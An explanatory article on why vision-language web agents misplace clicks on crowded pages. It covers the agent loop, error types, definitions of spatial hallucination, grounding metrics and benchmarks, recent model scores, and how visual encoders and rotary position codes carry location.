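# Why vision-language models misplace clicks on crowded web pages, and the shortage of data to train them

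## What is grounding on a web page, and what counts as an error?

A web agent is a program that uses a website on a person's behalf. The person writes a request, such as "add the second-cheapest kettle to the basket", and the program clicks, scrolls and types to carry it out. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, chooses the actions. Many agents show the model only a picture of the page, so its answer has to include a location in that picture. Grounding means finding the point or box on the screen that an instruction refers to.

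### The agent loop

The agent's software sends the model a screenshot of the page along with the request, and the model replies with an action. The software carries out the action in the browser and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes this loop, as does Anthropic's *Computer use tool* for Claude models. In Anthropic's format, a click consists of the action's name and a coordinate such as [640, 60], which means 640 pixels from the left edge of the image and 60 from the top. The action does not include the name of the button or link at that point.

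Ning, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of WebAgents*, write the loop as two formulas. With T for the user's instruction, s_t for the state of the page at step t and a_t for the action at that step, the model f produces

a_t = f(T, s_t, {a_1, …, a_{t−1}})

and the website S then moves to a new state, s_{t+1} = S(a_t). (The new state also depends on the old one, which the notation leaves out.) One bad click therefore has a long tail. It changes s_{t+1}, and the model has to choose every later action from a page it should not be on.

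Each action involves deciding what to do next, which researchers call planning, and finding where to do it, which is grounding. *WebChain* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate training tasks. The model gets a screenshot and a low-level instruction for grounding, and a screenshot, the overall goal and the history of earlier steps for planning. In the kettle task, planning means reading the prices, working out which kettle is second-cheapest and choosing to click its "Add" button. Grounding means locating that button. A single model often does both in one reply, and someone who has only the coordinate cannot tell which one went wrong.

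### Ways to name a target

A bounding box is the rectangle that encloses an element on the screen, described by the pixel positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges.

The browser works from the page's code rather than a picture. It uses the code to build the DOM (document object model), a tree of elements with each element's type, text and position. From the DOM it derives the accessibility tree, a simpler version for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. The accessibility tree holds each element's role and name, such as "button, Add". If a shop's developers gave all their buttons the same name, the tree has the same entry for each one.

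An agent can identify its target in three ways. It can give pixel coordinates. It can point to a DOM element, usually with a CSS selector, a short pattern that picks an element out of the DOM tree. Or it can use Set-of-Mark, in which software draws numbered labels on the screenshot and the model picks a number. Set-of-Mark requires the elements' locations, which on a web page usually come from the DOM.

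These methods fail differently. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a smartphone agent that tapped element 70 on a screen with only 66 labelled elements, and the program stopped with an error. A selector that matches nothing also produces an error. A coordinate within the screen never does, because there is always something at that point, even if it is only blank background.

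*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for working from pixels instead of the DOM, which lists every element with its position. Desktop and iPhone software often exposes no such structure. Where the structure exists, it is long and leaves out layout, images and icons. Its format also differs between platforms, while screenshots have the same form on all of them.

Only the second of these is really about the web. In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) collected 52 page states from tasks on real websites. On average, a page's DOM came to about 140,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and its screenshot to about 2,300. For 42% of the pages, the DOM exceeded the 128,000-token limit of GPT-4o, the model they used. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but an agent has to send the page again at each step, which costs money each time.

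The DOM also doesn't expose some content that a screenshot captures. Many payment forms are embedded in an iframe, a frame that displays a page from another site, and browsers restrict access to its contents. Many online maps are drawn by a script on a canvas, which is a single element in the DOM whatever it shows.

Pixels are not always the better choice. In the same experiment, GPT-4o picked the right targets for 2% of the page states from plain screenshots, 67% with Set-of-Mark and 73% from a shortened DOM. The 2% probably reflects that model more than the method. *Tuning Qwen2.5-VL to Improve Its Web Interaction Skills* (Yakovleva, Pärssinen and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model using only screenshots of 430 saved web pages, with one described element to click on each. The model succeeded 86% of the time in the hardest setting, and 94% after further training. This task was easier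 because the instruction already identified the element. OpenAI now offers developers one set of tools for screenshots and mouse actions, and another for reading page text and using the browser's own controls.

### Forty identical buttons

An example shopping page, shown on a screen 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, has forty products in five rows of eight below a header 120 pixels high. Several of the products are kettles. Each product has the same "Add" button, 88 pixels wide and 32 high. The instruction is "add the second-cheapest kettle to the basket". That kettle is fourth from the left in the second row, and its button has the bounding box [796, 464, 884, 496]. The button covers about one seven-hundredth of the screen, and the next identical button is 152 pixels to its right.

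| Outcome | Point the model gives | What lies there | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | (845, 478) | The right "Add" button | The kettle goes into the basket |
| Near miss | (845, 501) | Background, five pixels below the button | Nothing, or the product's own page opens |
| Neighbouring element | (1080, 480) | The "Add" button of the next product | The wrong product goes into the basket |
| Invented element | (1780, 60) | Blank header, where the model reports a "Sort by price" menu | Nothing |

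A grounding error is any predicted point or box that does not match the intended target, whatever the cause, so the last three rows all qualify. Counting errors regardless of cause matters most for the neighbouring button, where two different mistakes can produce the same coordinate. The model may have misread a price and chosen the wrong kettle, or chosen the right kettle and put the point in the wrong column.

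Clicking a neighbouring button is also the hardest error to catch afterwards. A near miss usually leaves the page unchanged, which an agent could notice from the next screenshot, but a click on the wrong "Add" button brings up the same confirmation as a click on the right one. Even visible misses often go uncorrected. Yakovleva and colleagues had their agent move the cursor before clicking so that it could check the position. The model corrected only 1.9% of first moves that missed the target before the extra training, compared with 35% afterwards.

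Most researchers count a click as correct if it falls inside the correct bounding box, and the hit rate is the share of clicks that do. This rule is convenient but too strict for web pages, where two elements often do the same thing. For example, a product's picture and its title both lead to the product's page, but a click on the title counts as wrong if the annotator drew the box around the picture. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) carried out the clicks of three models on a working demonstration shop and compared the results with those of the correct click. About a third of the clicks that the box rule rejected did what the instruction asked.

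*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) lists as a failure a case where a model clicked the words "First Name" instead of the text field beneath them. On many forms, clicking the label also puts the cursor in the field, and Yuan and colleagues would then count the click as correct. Clicking the wrong one of the forty "Add" buttons would still be an error, since each puts a different product in the basket.

### What "spatial hallucination" covers

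Researchers disagree about what this term, and "hallucination" generally, covers. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies "hallucination" to every systematic error of location, including points just outside the correct box, so the near miss at (845, 501) would count. The clicks it classified were on icons scattered over Windows wallpapers, not on web pages. *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only when a model chooses a similar element by mistake or gives plausible coordinates for a nonexistent one, and contrasts both cases with "minor perception errors". Under this definition, clicking the neighbouring button is still a hallucination, but the near miss is not.

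*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang et al., 2026) gives a more formal definition. An action is hallucinated if the model gives it a higher probability than the best available action and its expected result is worse by more than a set tolerance. "Best available" means best given the screenshot and the history, so an agent that fails because the page did not show a necessary fact is not hallucinating. The test depends on how bad the result is and ignores how far the click lands from the target's box, so a five-pixel miss could pass or fail depending on what the click triggers.

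Outside work on interfaces, "spatial hallucination" often refers to errors that don't involve clicking. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Spatial Relations through Constraint-Aware Prompting* (Wu, Liu and He, 2025) studies models that give wrong positions for objects in an image. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) uses the term for video descriptions that put something on the left when it is on the right.

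For web pages, "spatial hallucination" is most useful as a narrow term for a grounding error in which the model confidently gives a location that the screenshot does not support. Placing the "Sort by price" menu in the blank header is a clear case, while the near miss is an ordinary grounding error. Choosing the neighbouring button is a borderline case, because the button exists but does not belong to the second-cheapest kettle. Confidence is also hard to judge from the output, since a bare pair of coordinates looks the same whether the model was nearly certain or close to guessing.

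### The claim about scarce annotations

Fan and colleagues, whose dataset WebChain consists of recorded human sessions on real websites, write that vision-language models still suffer from "spatial hallucinations and grounding errors", above all on dense and cluttered web pages. They do not define spatial hallucination. They say this limitation is "largely attributed to the scarcity of fine-grained grounding data" that links a high-level intent to precise bounding boxes and DOM elements. They present WebChain as the remedy, so their explanation is also an argument for their dataset.

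Fan and colleagues cite only one work, *SeeClick* (2024), for the errors on dense pages. In it, Cheng and colleagues blamed dense text and numerous icons for poor grounding, but they were comparing screenshots with photographs, not crowded web pages with sparse ones. The models they tested date from 2023, and the best, their own, had an average hit rate of 53.4% on a mixed set of phone, desktop and web screenshots. Yuan and colleagues measured 93 to 96% for the strongest open models on a corrected version of that set. *SeeClick* therefore cannot show that the errors persist in 2026, or that crowding on web pages causes them. Fan and colleagues cite nothing for the shortage of training data or for its role as the main cause. They write that the errors are "attributed" to the shortage, but don't say by whom.

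The claimed shortage is of aligned annotations, each of which ties one intent to a bounding box and to the matching DOM element. For the shopping page, one such record would tie "add the second-cheapest kettle to the basket" to the box [796, 464, 884, 496] and to the button inside that kettle's entry in the DOM. Records that tie only a description to a location are much easier to get. Cheng and colleagues collected them automatically from about 300,000 web pages by taking each element's visible text or hover text and its position from the page's code. Applied to the forty buttons, that method yields forty records with the text "Add" and forty different boxes, but no information about when to click each button.

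An intent becomes harder to ground than a description as its wording moves further from what is on the screen. Yakovleva and colleagues turned plain descriptions into more natural requests, such as "Switch the website's language to English" for an element that displays "English". Success changed by only one or two points. Yuan and colleagues had a language model rewrite each instruction as a user's task, so that a click on the link "1.25.0" became "Go to the admin configuration page". Hit rates fell by 10 to 16 points. Some of that fall comes from bad rewriting, since 10 of the 100 rewrites they checked were clearly unfit. The rest is probably because the rewritten task no longer contains the link's text, whereas the language request still contains the word "English" for a model to match.

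## How are grounding errors measured, and how accurate are models now?

Almost every published accuracy figure for grounding is a hit rate. For N instructions, with p_i for the model's point and B_i for the correct box,

hit rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[p_i ∈ B_i]

The term 1[p_i ∈ B_i] equals 1 if the point lies inside the box and 0 otherwise. Normally, an answer that the scoring software cannot read counts as a miss.

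The hit rate doesn't measure how far a click lands from an element's centre, so the same error in pixels can be a hit on one element and a miss on another. The second-cheapest kettle's "Add" button is 88 pixels wide and 32 high, with its centre at (840, 480). A click 10 pixels from that centre in any direction lands on the button. The shop might also show a heart icon, 16 pixels square, beside each button for saving the product to a wish list. If the kettle's heart has the box [900, 472, 916, 488], its centre is at (908, 480), and a click 10 pixels to the right of that, at (918, 480), misses by two pixels.

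A model's hit rate therefore depends partly on the sizes of the targets in the test. With the same errors in pixels, a model would score lower on a test of heart icons than on a test of "Add" buttons.

### Boxes, distances and outcomes

Some models return a box instead of a point. The usual measure for these is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box P shares with the correct box G, divided by the area that the two cover together:

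IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a model draws the "Add" button's box at the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 78/98, or about 0.80. The same shift gives 6/26 for the heart, or about 0.23. Under the common rule that an IoU of 0.5 or more is a match, only the button's box counts as a match.

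IoU makes little distinction between a box that is too large and one that is too small. For some actions the difference matters: a box that cuts off the end of an invoice number loses part of the number, while a slightly loose one does no harm. Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *PointerBench*, score the two errors separately:

coverage = |P ∩ G| / |G|  precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|

They accept a box with coverage of at least 0.90 and precision of at least 0.70. A loose box of 100 by 40 pixels around the whole "Add" button passes, with coverage of 1 and precision of 0.70. A box that matches the button except that it stops 18 pixels short of the right edge fails, with coverage of 0.80. The second box has the higher IoU, at 0.80 against 0.70.

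Distance-based scores are less strict because they give some credit for near misses. Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, divide each distance by the diagonal of the correct box, so the same error counts for more on a small target. A distance of ten pixels is 0.11 diagonals for the "Add" button and 0.44 for the heart. They measure from the average of the points a model gave for one element under different wordings, not from the element itself, so the score measures consistency. A model that clicked the same wrong place every time would get a perfect score of zero, so the score is of little use without the share of points outside the box, which they also report.

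All of these measures treat the box as the only right answer. To compare the results of clicks instead, Yuan and colleagues use software that opens the page in a browser, hovers over the point, records the page, clicks, and records the page again. It blocks any request that would change data on the server, so every click starts from the same page. It then classifies the result as the first match in a fixed list: a move to another address, a new window, a request that would change data, a dialog, a visible change on the page, or nothing. A click is correct if its result matches the most common result of clicks inside the correct box.

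They ran this on the demonstration shop and on Gitea, a web application for hosting code. The box differed from the area that produced the right result in 31% of the shop's working targets and 18% of Gitea's, mostly because a second link led to the same place. The effect on scores was modest. GTA1-7B, a model trained mainly to locate interface elements, hit the box on 90.1% of the shop's items and got the right result on 92.6%. On Gitea the figures were 81.1% and 83.2%. The web pages were working ones, but the instructions quoted each element's own text, which makes the task easier.

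Scoring a click by its result requires a working site. For still screenshots, Yuan and colleagues had to judge by eye whether a click outside the target box would have worked. They judged that 14.4% of the rejected clicks on web screenshots would have worked, compared with about 1% on phone and desktop screenshots, so counting only clicks inside the box understates accuracy mainly on the web.

### The tests, and how much of them is web

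ScreenSpot is a set of phone, desktop and web screenshots that Cheng and colleagues published with *SeeClick*. It has 1,272 instructions, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). Some of its boxes were wrong and some of its instructions were ambiguous, so ScreenSpot-v2 relabels 11.3% of the items.

ScreenSpot-v2 no longer separates good models from each other. *GroundAnything* (2026) introduces a model that scores 95.6%, compared with 94.9% for the model it builds on. Yuan and colleagues found that in 29 recent papers, a new model's score typically differed from that of the strongest earlier model of its size by 1.15 points, in either direction. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changed its score by up to 2.6 points. None of the 29 papers reported how much scores varied between seeds.

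The tests' labels are also open to doubt. In *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew 500 items at random from each of six tests, mixed them, and had annotators check them without knowing which test each came from. An item counted as wrong if the box was badly placed, if the instruction fitted several elements but only one had a label, or if nothing in the box matched the instruction. The table gives each test's error rate. The researchers' own test had the lowest, and they trained the annotators, so the ranking deserves some caution.

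| Test | Items | Screens | Web pages | Faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 1,272 | Phone, desktop, web | Yes | Not checked |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 | Phone, desktop, web | Yes | 10.8% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | 23 professional desktop programs | Listed as desktop only | 4.6% |
| OSWorld-G | 564 | 8 desktop programs | Listed as desktop only | 14.2% |
| UI-Vision | 5,479 | 83 desktop programs | Listed as desktop only | 10.4% |
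| VenusBench-GD | 6,166 | Phone, desktop, web | 449 of 2,172 screenshots, from 36 websites | 2.6% |

A model can score above 95% on ScreenSpot-v2 even though about 11% of the benchmark's labels are faulty, so most of the faults must be minor. For example, a labeled box that is 50% larger than the button still contains nearly every correct click.

ScreenSpot-Pro uses much larger screenshots, from 1920 by 1080 to 6016 by 3384 pixels, of programs such as engineering and office software. Its smallest target covers about 1/60,000 of the screen, compared with 1/700 for the "Add" button. UI-Vision divides its items into basic, functional and spatial instructions, and *GroundCascade* (2026) reports the unweighted average of the three category scores. In OSWorld-G, 54 of the 564 items have no correct location because the instruction refers to something that isn't on the screen. Some researchers drop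 these and report scores on the other 510, which are hard to compare with scores on the full set.

None of these three benchmarks specifically tests web pages, though OSWorld-G may include some, since its screenshots come from agents working in OSWorld, an environment with both web and desktop applications. A high score on ScreenSpot-Pro is evidence that a model can locate small targets on crowded desktop screens, but it applies to crowded web pages only to the extent that the two are similar.

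Of the later tests in the table, only VenusBench-GD has a known number of web screenshots, about a fifth of its total. In its three basic tasks, the model finds an element by its type or text, its position, or its appearance. The three advanced tasks involve an element's function ("add to cart"), reasoning about the page, or an instruction that matches no element. A typical reasoning item is to book the ticket with the third-highest price and the latest departure, much like finding the second-cheapest kettle.

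Holo1.5-72B did best on the basic tasks, hitting 85% of the targets. UI-Venus-Ground-72B did best on the reasoning tasks with 46%, though that score reflects planning errors as well as grounding errors. When the target element did not exist, 13 of the 18 specialist models scored zero because they never declined to give a location. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose model not built mainly for operating interfaces, correctly declined 78% of the time.

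VenusBench-GD is harder than ordinary use by design. Zhou and colleagues started with about 28,000 labelled elements for the basic tasks and kept 3,459 items, partly by removing those that were too easy for leading models. They report their main results by type of task, so the results don't show how accuracy differs between web pages and phone screens. The commercial models they tested are also old. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 11% and 18% overall, but their successors do far better on other tests.

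### Scores in late 2026

Progress is easiest to see on ScreenSpot-Pro. Among the published scores that Jandial and colleagues collected for models from 2024 and 2025, OS-Atlas-7B had 18.9%, OpenAI's Operator 36.6% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 61.6%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools and 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also listed 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, a score taken from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. *GroundAnything* reports 93.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which is seven or eight more items out of 1,581 than in OpenAI's result.

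Whether a model uses tools matters in these comparisons, because a second look at part of the screen can change the score as much as a new model does. *MHVF* (2026) lists a published score of 87.9% for GPT-5.5 when software first crops the screenshot around the likely target, 11 points above what its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored without such help. It also lists two models with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, that scored about 80% with similar methods.

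GPT-6 Astra still misses about 7% of the items in ScreenSpot-Pro. Zhou and colleagues judged 4.6% of the labels faulty, so some of the misses may be due to those labels, and the benchmark has little room left to show improvement.

Scores vary widely between tests, so quoting only one can make grounding look nearly solved or badly broken. The model in *GroundAnything* scored 95.6% on ScreenSpot-v2, 81.2% on OSWorld-G and 76.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), which makes a model look again at promising regions, scored 77.8% on OSWorld-G and 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but only 44.7% on UI-Vision.

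OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models scored above. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use. The newest models probably score somewhat higher.

### PointerBench

Sacco and colleagues published *PointerBench* in October 2026 to find out where strong models still miss. It has 1,500 items in three sets of 500. The Sheets set uses spreadsheets, with targets such as cells, headers and the thin borders users drag to resize columns. The Text set uses documents in six languages, with targets ranging from whole words to the caret position, the gap between two characters where the cursor goes. The Pro set covers icons, text and other controls in 100 professional programs.

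Every screenshot is 1024 by 768 pixels. Sacco and colleagues chose this small size because thin targets become much harder to hit on larger screens and models take longer to process larger images. They generated all the screens, so the results do not come from real websites. Clicking the exact centre of every screen would score 0.3%.

| System | Sheets | Text | Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
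| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| MVP with Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% | 59.3% |
| GTA1-32B | 65.0% | 29.6% | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 54.5% |

The best result among the specialists, 59.3%, came from MVP, a method that runs the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-32B on several views of the same screenshot and combines the answers. Without MVP, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 50.7%. The best model trained for grounding, GTA1-32B, scored 54.9%.

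The specialists score lower on the Text set partly because of how it is scored. The correct answer to 134 of its 500 items is a box, and most specialists can return only a point, which always counts as a failure. MVP's 34.0% on the whole set works out to about 46% on the 366 items that call for a point. Claude Fable 5 still scores much higher on those items, at about 75%.

The results on text fall steeply as the target shrinks:

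| System | Words (112 items) | Characters (27) | Punctuation (23) | Carets (187) | Boxes around text (134) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 70.4% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.9% | 51.9% | 39.1% | 62.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8% | 48.1% | 56.5% | 51.9% | 30.6% |
| GTA1-32B | 70.5% | 11.1% | 39.1% | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The set has only 27 characters and 23 punctuation marks, so one item changes a score by about four points, and the order of those two columns is unreliable. The drop from words to carets is based on far more items and holds for every system in the table. On carets directly before, after or between words, none of the leading general-purpose models reached 50%. When their boxes were wrong, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 mostly drew them too large, while GPT-5.6 Sol mostly cut off part of the text.

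Few web tasks involve placing a cursor between two letters. The Pro set is closer to the shopping page, with a median target that covers 0.13% of the screen, almost the same share as the "Add" button. Icons make up 38% of its items but 57.3% of the combined failures of the four leading models (the three Claude and GPT models in the table and GPT-5.6 Luna, a lower-scoring version). These models hit between 89% and 93% of the text targets and between 70% and 75% of the icons. An icon usually has no words to match, so the model has to work out what the picture stands for before it can choose where to click.

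Target size also matters, though less than might be expected. Systems were on average 10.7 points more accurate on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest, but Sacco and colleagues note that size does not fully explain the errors.

Scores also depend on factors unrelated to visual ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.5% with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 77.7% with a moderate amount of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 3.1%, mostly because it wrote coordinates in a different scale from the one in the instructions. Among models that followed the instructions, scores have risen quickly, from 23.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 46.2% for GPT-5.4, 59.9% for GPT-5.5 and 77.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

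### What one screenshot and one instruction leave out

A typical test item pairs one still screenshot with one instruction. A user could word the same request in many other ways, and a model that succeeds with one wording may fail with another.

Jandial and colleagues measured grounding errors on Windows desktop software. They narrowed 173 screenshots to 100, with one hard-to-find element in each. GPT-4.1 then described each element in many ways, by its looks, its neighbours or the part of the screen it belonged to. Automatic checks and a manual review left 1,712 instructions, about 17 for each element. Operator missed the target element's box on 13.5% of them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 20.6% and Jedi-7B on 77.4%.

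The ranking differs from the one on ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 25 points higher than Operator on ScreenSpot-Pro but missed more often here. Jedi-7B also scored higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than UGround-V1-7B, but UGround-V1-7B missed only 22.6% of the varied instructions.

The difficulty lies mostly in the kind of clue an instruction gives, and ordinary rewording did little harm. When Jandial and colleagues introduced spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases, nine of the twelve models missed fewer than 5% of the instructions. The researchers changed only the clearest instruction for each element, which models had the best chance of getting right. Models missed more often as descriptions lost visual detail, and most often when only a position was left, as in "the icon between the list and the sidebar".

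Jandial and colleagues also built an agent that searches for instructions on which a given model fails. It analyzes the instructions the model got right, identifies what made them easy, and writes harder ones, for up to ten rounds. The abstract reports a success rate of up to 84%, which is the share of failure-causing instructions that people judged to describe the element accurately. It is not a failure rate, because it excludes attempts that did not make the model fail. The agent was run on 50 screenshots against two small models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B. When given the valid instructions, Operator failed on 12.5% of one model's set and 16.7% of the other's. Qwen2.5-VL-32B failed on about 40%.

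The study is good evidence that testing only one wording per element can overstate a model's accuracy, but weak evidence of how often current models fail on web pages, because it tested models from 2025 or earlier and none of its screens were web pages.

Tests can also vary the target's surroundings. Jandial and colleagues shrank each screenshot into a window on top of a desktop background, and Operator's miss rate rose from 13.5% to 33.1%. Because this change both made the target smaller and added clutter, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) varies only the target's position, by inserting an artificial icon into a high-resolution screenshot and testing whether the model can click it at each position in a 40-by-40 grid. Each model had its own "blind zones", parts of the screen where its accuracy fell below 80%. Ordinary tests cannot reveal these zones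 because they keep each target in one place.

A page can also change state. On the shopping page, a cookie banner may cover the second row when the page first loads, an open menu may hide the header, and the "Add" button may turn into plus and minus buttons after a click. A test with one screenshot of the page covers only one of these states. FineState-Bench, a recent test that Sacco and colleagues mention, includes the state of elements on web pages and in phone and desktop software. Other researchers have built tests, including GUI-HalluBench, GUI-Perturbed and GUI-Primitives, around particular mistakes.

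### Ten clicks in a row

Users care whether the whole task succeeds, and small differences in click accuracy compound over many clicks. Suppose a task takes ten clicks, each click independently hits its target with probability p, and a single miss ruins the task. The task then succeeds with probability p^10, which is about 0.60 when p = 0.95 and about 0.90 when p = 0.99. Raising the hit rate by these four points cuts failures from about four tasks in ten to one in ten.

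The clicks are not independent, however. Misses cluster on difficult pages, on difficult kinds of instruction and, if *ScreenHaystack* is right, in particular parts of the screen. Suppose a model hits every target in half of all tasks and 90% of targets in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it completes every task in the first half and 35% in the second, or 67% overall, compared with the 60% that the simple formula gives. Applied to the average, the formula underestimates the completion rate whenever some tasks are harder than others.

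Clustering also makes retries less useful. An agent that misses a heart icon will probably miss it again on a second try, because it has the same instruction and nearly the same screenshot.

Success over a series of clicks also depends on whether the agent recovers from its misses. If a click hits its target with probability p, and the agent notices and repairs a share r of its misses, the chance that a click ends well rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. Yakovleva and colleagues' agent had a correction rate of 1.9% before its extra training and 35% after. With p = 0.95, those rates would give a 60% and a 72% chance that ten clicks all end well. The formula assumes that a miss does no damage before the repair. That is true of a click on blank background but not of a click on "Place order", and it is true of a click on the wrong product's "Add" button only if the agent later checks the basket.

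Multiplying per-click accuracy over a series of clicks can poorly predict performance on real work, as OpenAI's own figures show. GPT-5.6 Sol hit 76.9% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, and at that rate ten clicks in a row would all succeed only 7% of the time. Yet it scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of whole desktop tasks that took it about 75 minutes each. Partial credit on that test explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from easier targets than ScreenSpot-Pro's, recovery after misses, and steps that need no click, such as keyboard shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro and 7 points higher on OSWorld 2.0. The two models differ in planning as well as grounding, so better clicks may account for only part of those 7 points.

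## How does a vision-language model turn a screenshot into a click?

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a language model. The encoder turns the screenshot into vectors (lists of numbers), and the merger converts these into the form that the language model takes in. The language model then processes them together with the instruction and writes the reply. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout for a widely used family of open models. The target's location can lose precision at each step from the pixels of the screenshot to the few digits of text in the reply.

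### From pixels to patches

Software usually shrinks a large screenshot first, because larger images take more computation. If a model accepts images up to 1440 pixels wide, the 1920 by 1080 shopping page shrinks to 1440 by 810, and every length on it falls by a quarter. The "Add" button goes from 88 by 32 pixels to 66 by 24, and the heart icon beside it goes from 16 pixels square to 12.

The encoder then cuts the image into small square patches and produces a vector for each. Many models merge the vectors from each two-by-two block of patches into one before the language model receives them. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) gives the sizes for two open models: Qwen2.5-VL merges a grid of 96 by 96 patches into 48 by 48, and InternVL3.5 merges 32 by 32 into 16 by 16. InternVL3.5 works on square tiles of 448 pixels, so each merged patch covers 28 by 28 pixels. With merged patches of that size,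 the shrunken shopping page would take about 51 columns and 29 rows, or roughly 1,500 patches. The full-size page would take about 2,600.

The shrunken heart has an area of 144 pixels, about 18% of the 784 in a merged patch, and it is split between two patches. It occupies the box [675, 354, 687, 366], and the border between two rows of patches crosses it at y = 364. The upper patch gets ten of the heart's twelve rows of pixels, which fill 15% of that patch, and the lower patch gets the other two, which fill 3%. The rest of both patches is blank background.

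Later steps cannot restore detail that shrinking removed. A 12-pixel heart is probably still recognisable, but a 16-pixel icon on a screenshot 6016 pixels wide, the largest size in ScreenSpot-Pro, would be under four pixels wide once the screenshot was shrunk to the same 1440-pixel width.

After patches are merged, the resulting vector can still hold information about where inside the merged patch something lies. In *Seg2Click*, Wang and Huang (2026) trained a small network to mark the target region pixel by pixel, using vectors from different stages of one model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the network hit 42.4% of targets using the merged vectors and 22.0% using the finer, unmerged ones. Merged vectors hold position information less reliably for small things, because the same numbers also have to describe everything else in the patch.

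### What reaches the language model

A patch's content does not show where the patch was in the screenshot, so the encoder adds a position code. Researchers disagree about how much of this position information remains in what the language model receives.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recover a quantity from a model's internal vectors. The probes recovered the positions of data points on charts with 100% accuracy from the vision encoders of three models, but did worse on vectors from the language models. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, probed for the position of every patch in a photograph. The probes could recover it from the encoder's early layers, but it had mostly disappeared by the last layers, where the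 four corners were still the clearest. The language model then rebuilt the layout over its first 7 to 13 layers. Position may have survived better in the charts because they had a few marks on a plain background.

Qwen3-VL has a feature that may help with this. It adds vectors from three levels of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so the language model does not depend on the encoder's last layer alone.

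Schaumlöffel and colleagues also blocked the language model's access to an object's patches a few layers at a time. The results suggested that the model first identifies the object and then works out its box. If models process web pages the same way, a model that has chosen the wrong kettle's "Add" button could still compute that button's position correctly.

They conclude that the predicted box depends on how far the object's patches extend and hardly at all on how the patches are arranged inside it. The evidence that arrangement matters so little is mixed. Shuffling the patches inside an object left the scores of the older LLaVA models almost unchanged, but cut InternVL3.5's from 72.6% to 37.7%. All the images were photographs, though, and the edges of a heart icon spread over two mostly blank patches are much harder to find than those of a dog or a car.

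### Position codes for rows and columns

Inside the language model, tokens exchange information through attention. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first takes from the second. Most current models put position into this product by rotating the vectors, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE). They split each vector of length d into pairs of numbers and turn pair j of the token at position m by the angle m·θ_j, where

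θ_j = b^(−2j/d)

and b is a constant. For a token at position m with query q and a token at position n with key k, the score becomes

s = qᵀ R(n − m) k

where R stands for all the rotations together. Only the distance between the two tokens enters the score. The first pairs turn quickly from one position to the next, which separates close neighbours. The last pairs turn slowly, which tells near from far.

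One position number per token is enough for text, but a screenshot has rows and columns. MRoPE, the multimodal version of rotary position embedding, gives each token three numbers, for time (used in video), height and width, and divides the pairs of vector dimensions among them. All patches of one screenshot share the same time number.

The original MRoPE assigned the fast pairs to time, the middle pairs to height and the slow pairs to width. The table shows the effect in a toy model with six pairs and b = 10,000, alongside the interleaved version, which assigns pairs to time, height and width in turn.

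| Pair | Turn per step | Original MRoPE | Interleaved MRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57° | Time | Width |
| 2 | 12° | Time | Height |
| 3 | 2.7° | Height | Time |
| 4 | 0.57° | Height | Width |
| 5 | 0.12° | Width | Height |
| 6 | 0.03° | Width | Time |

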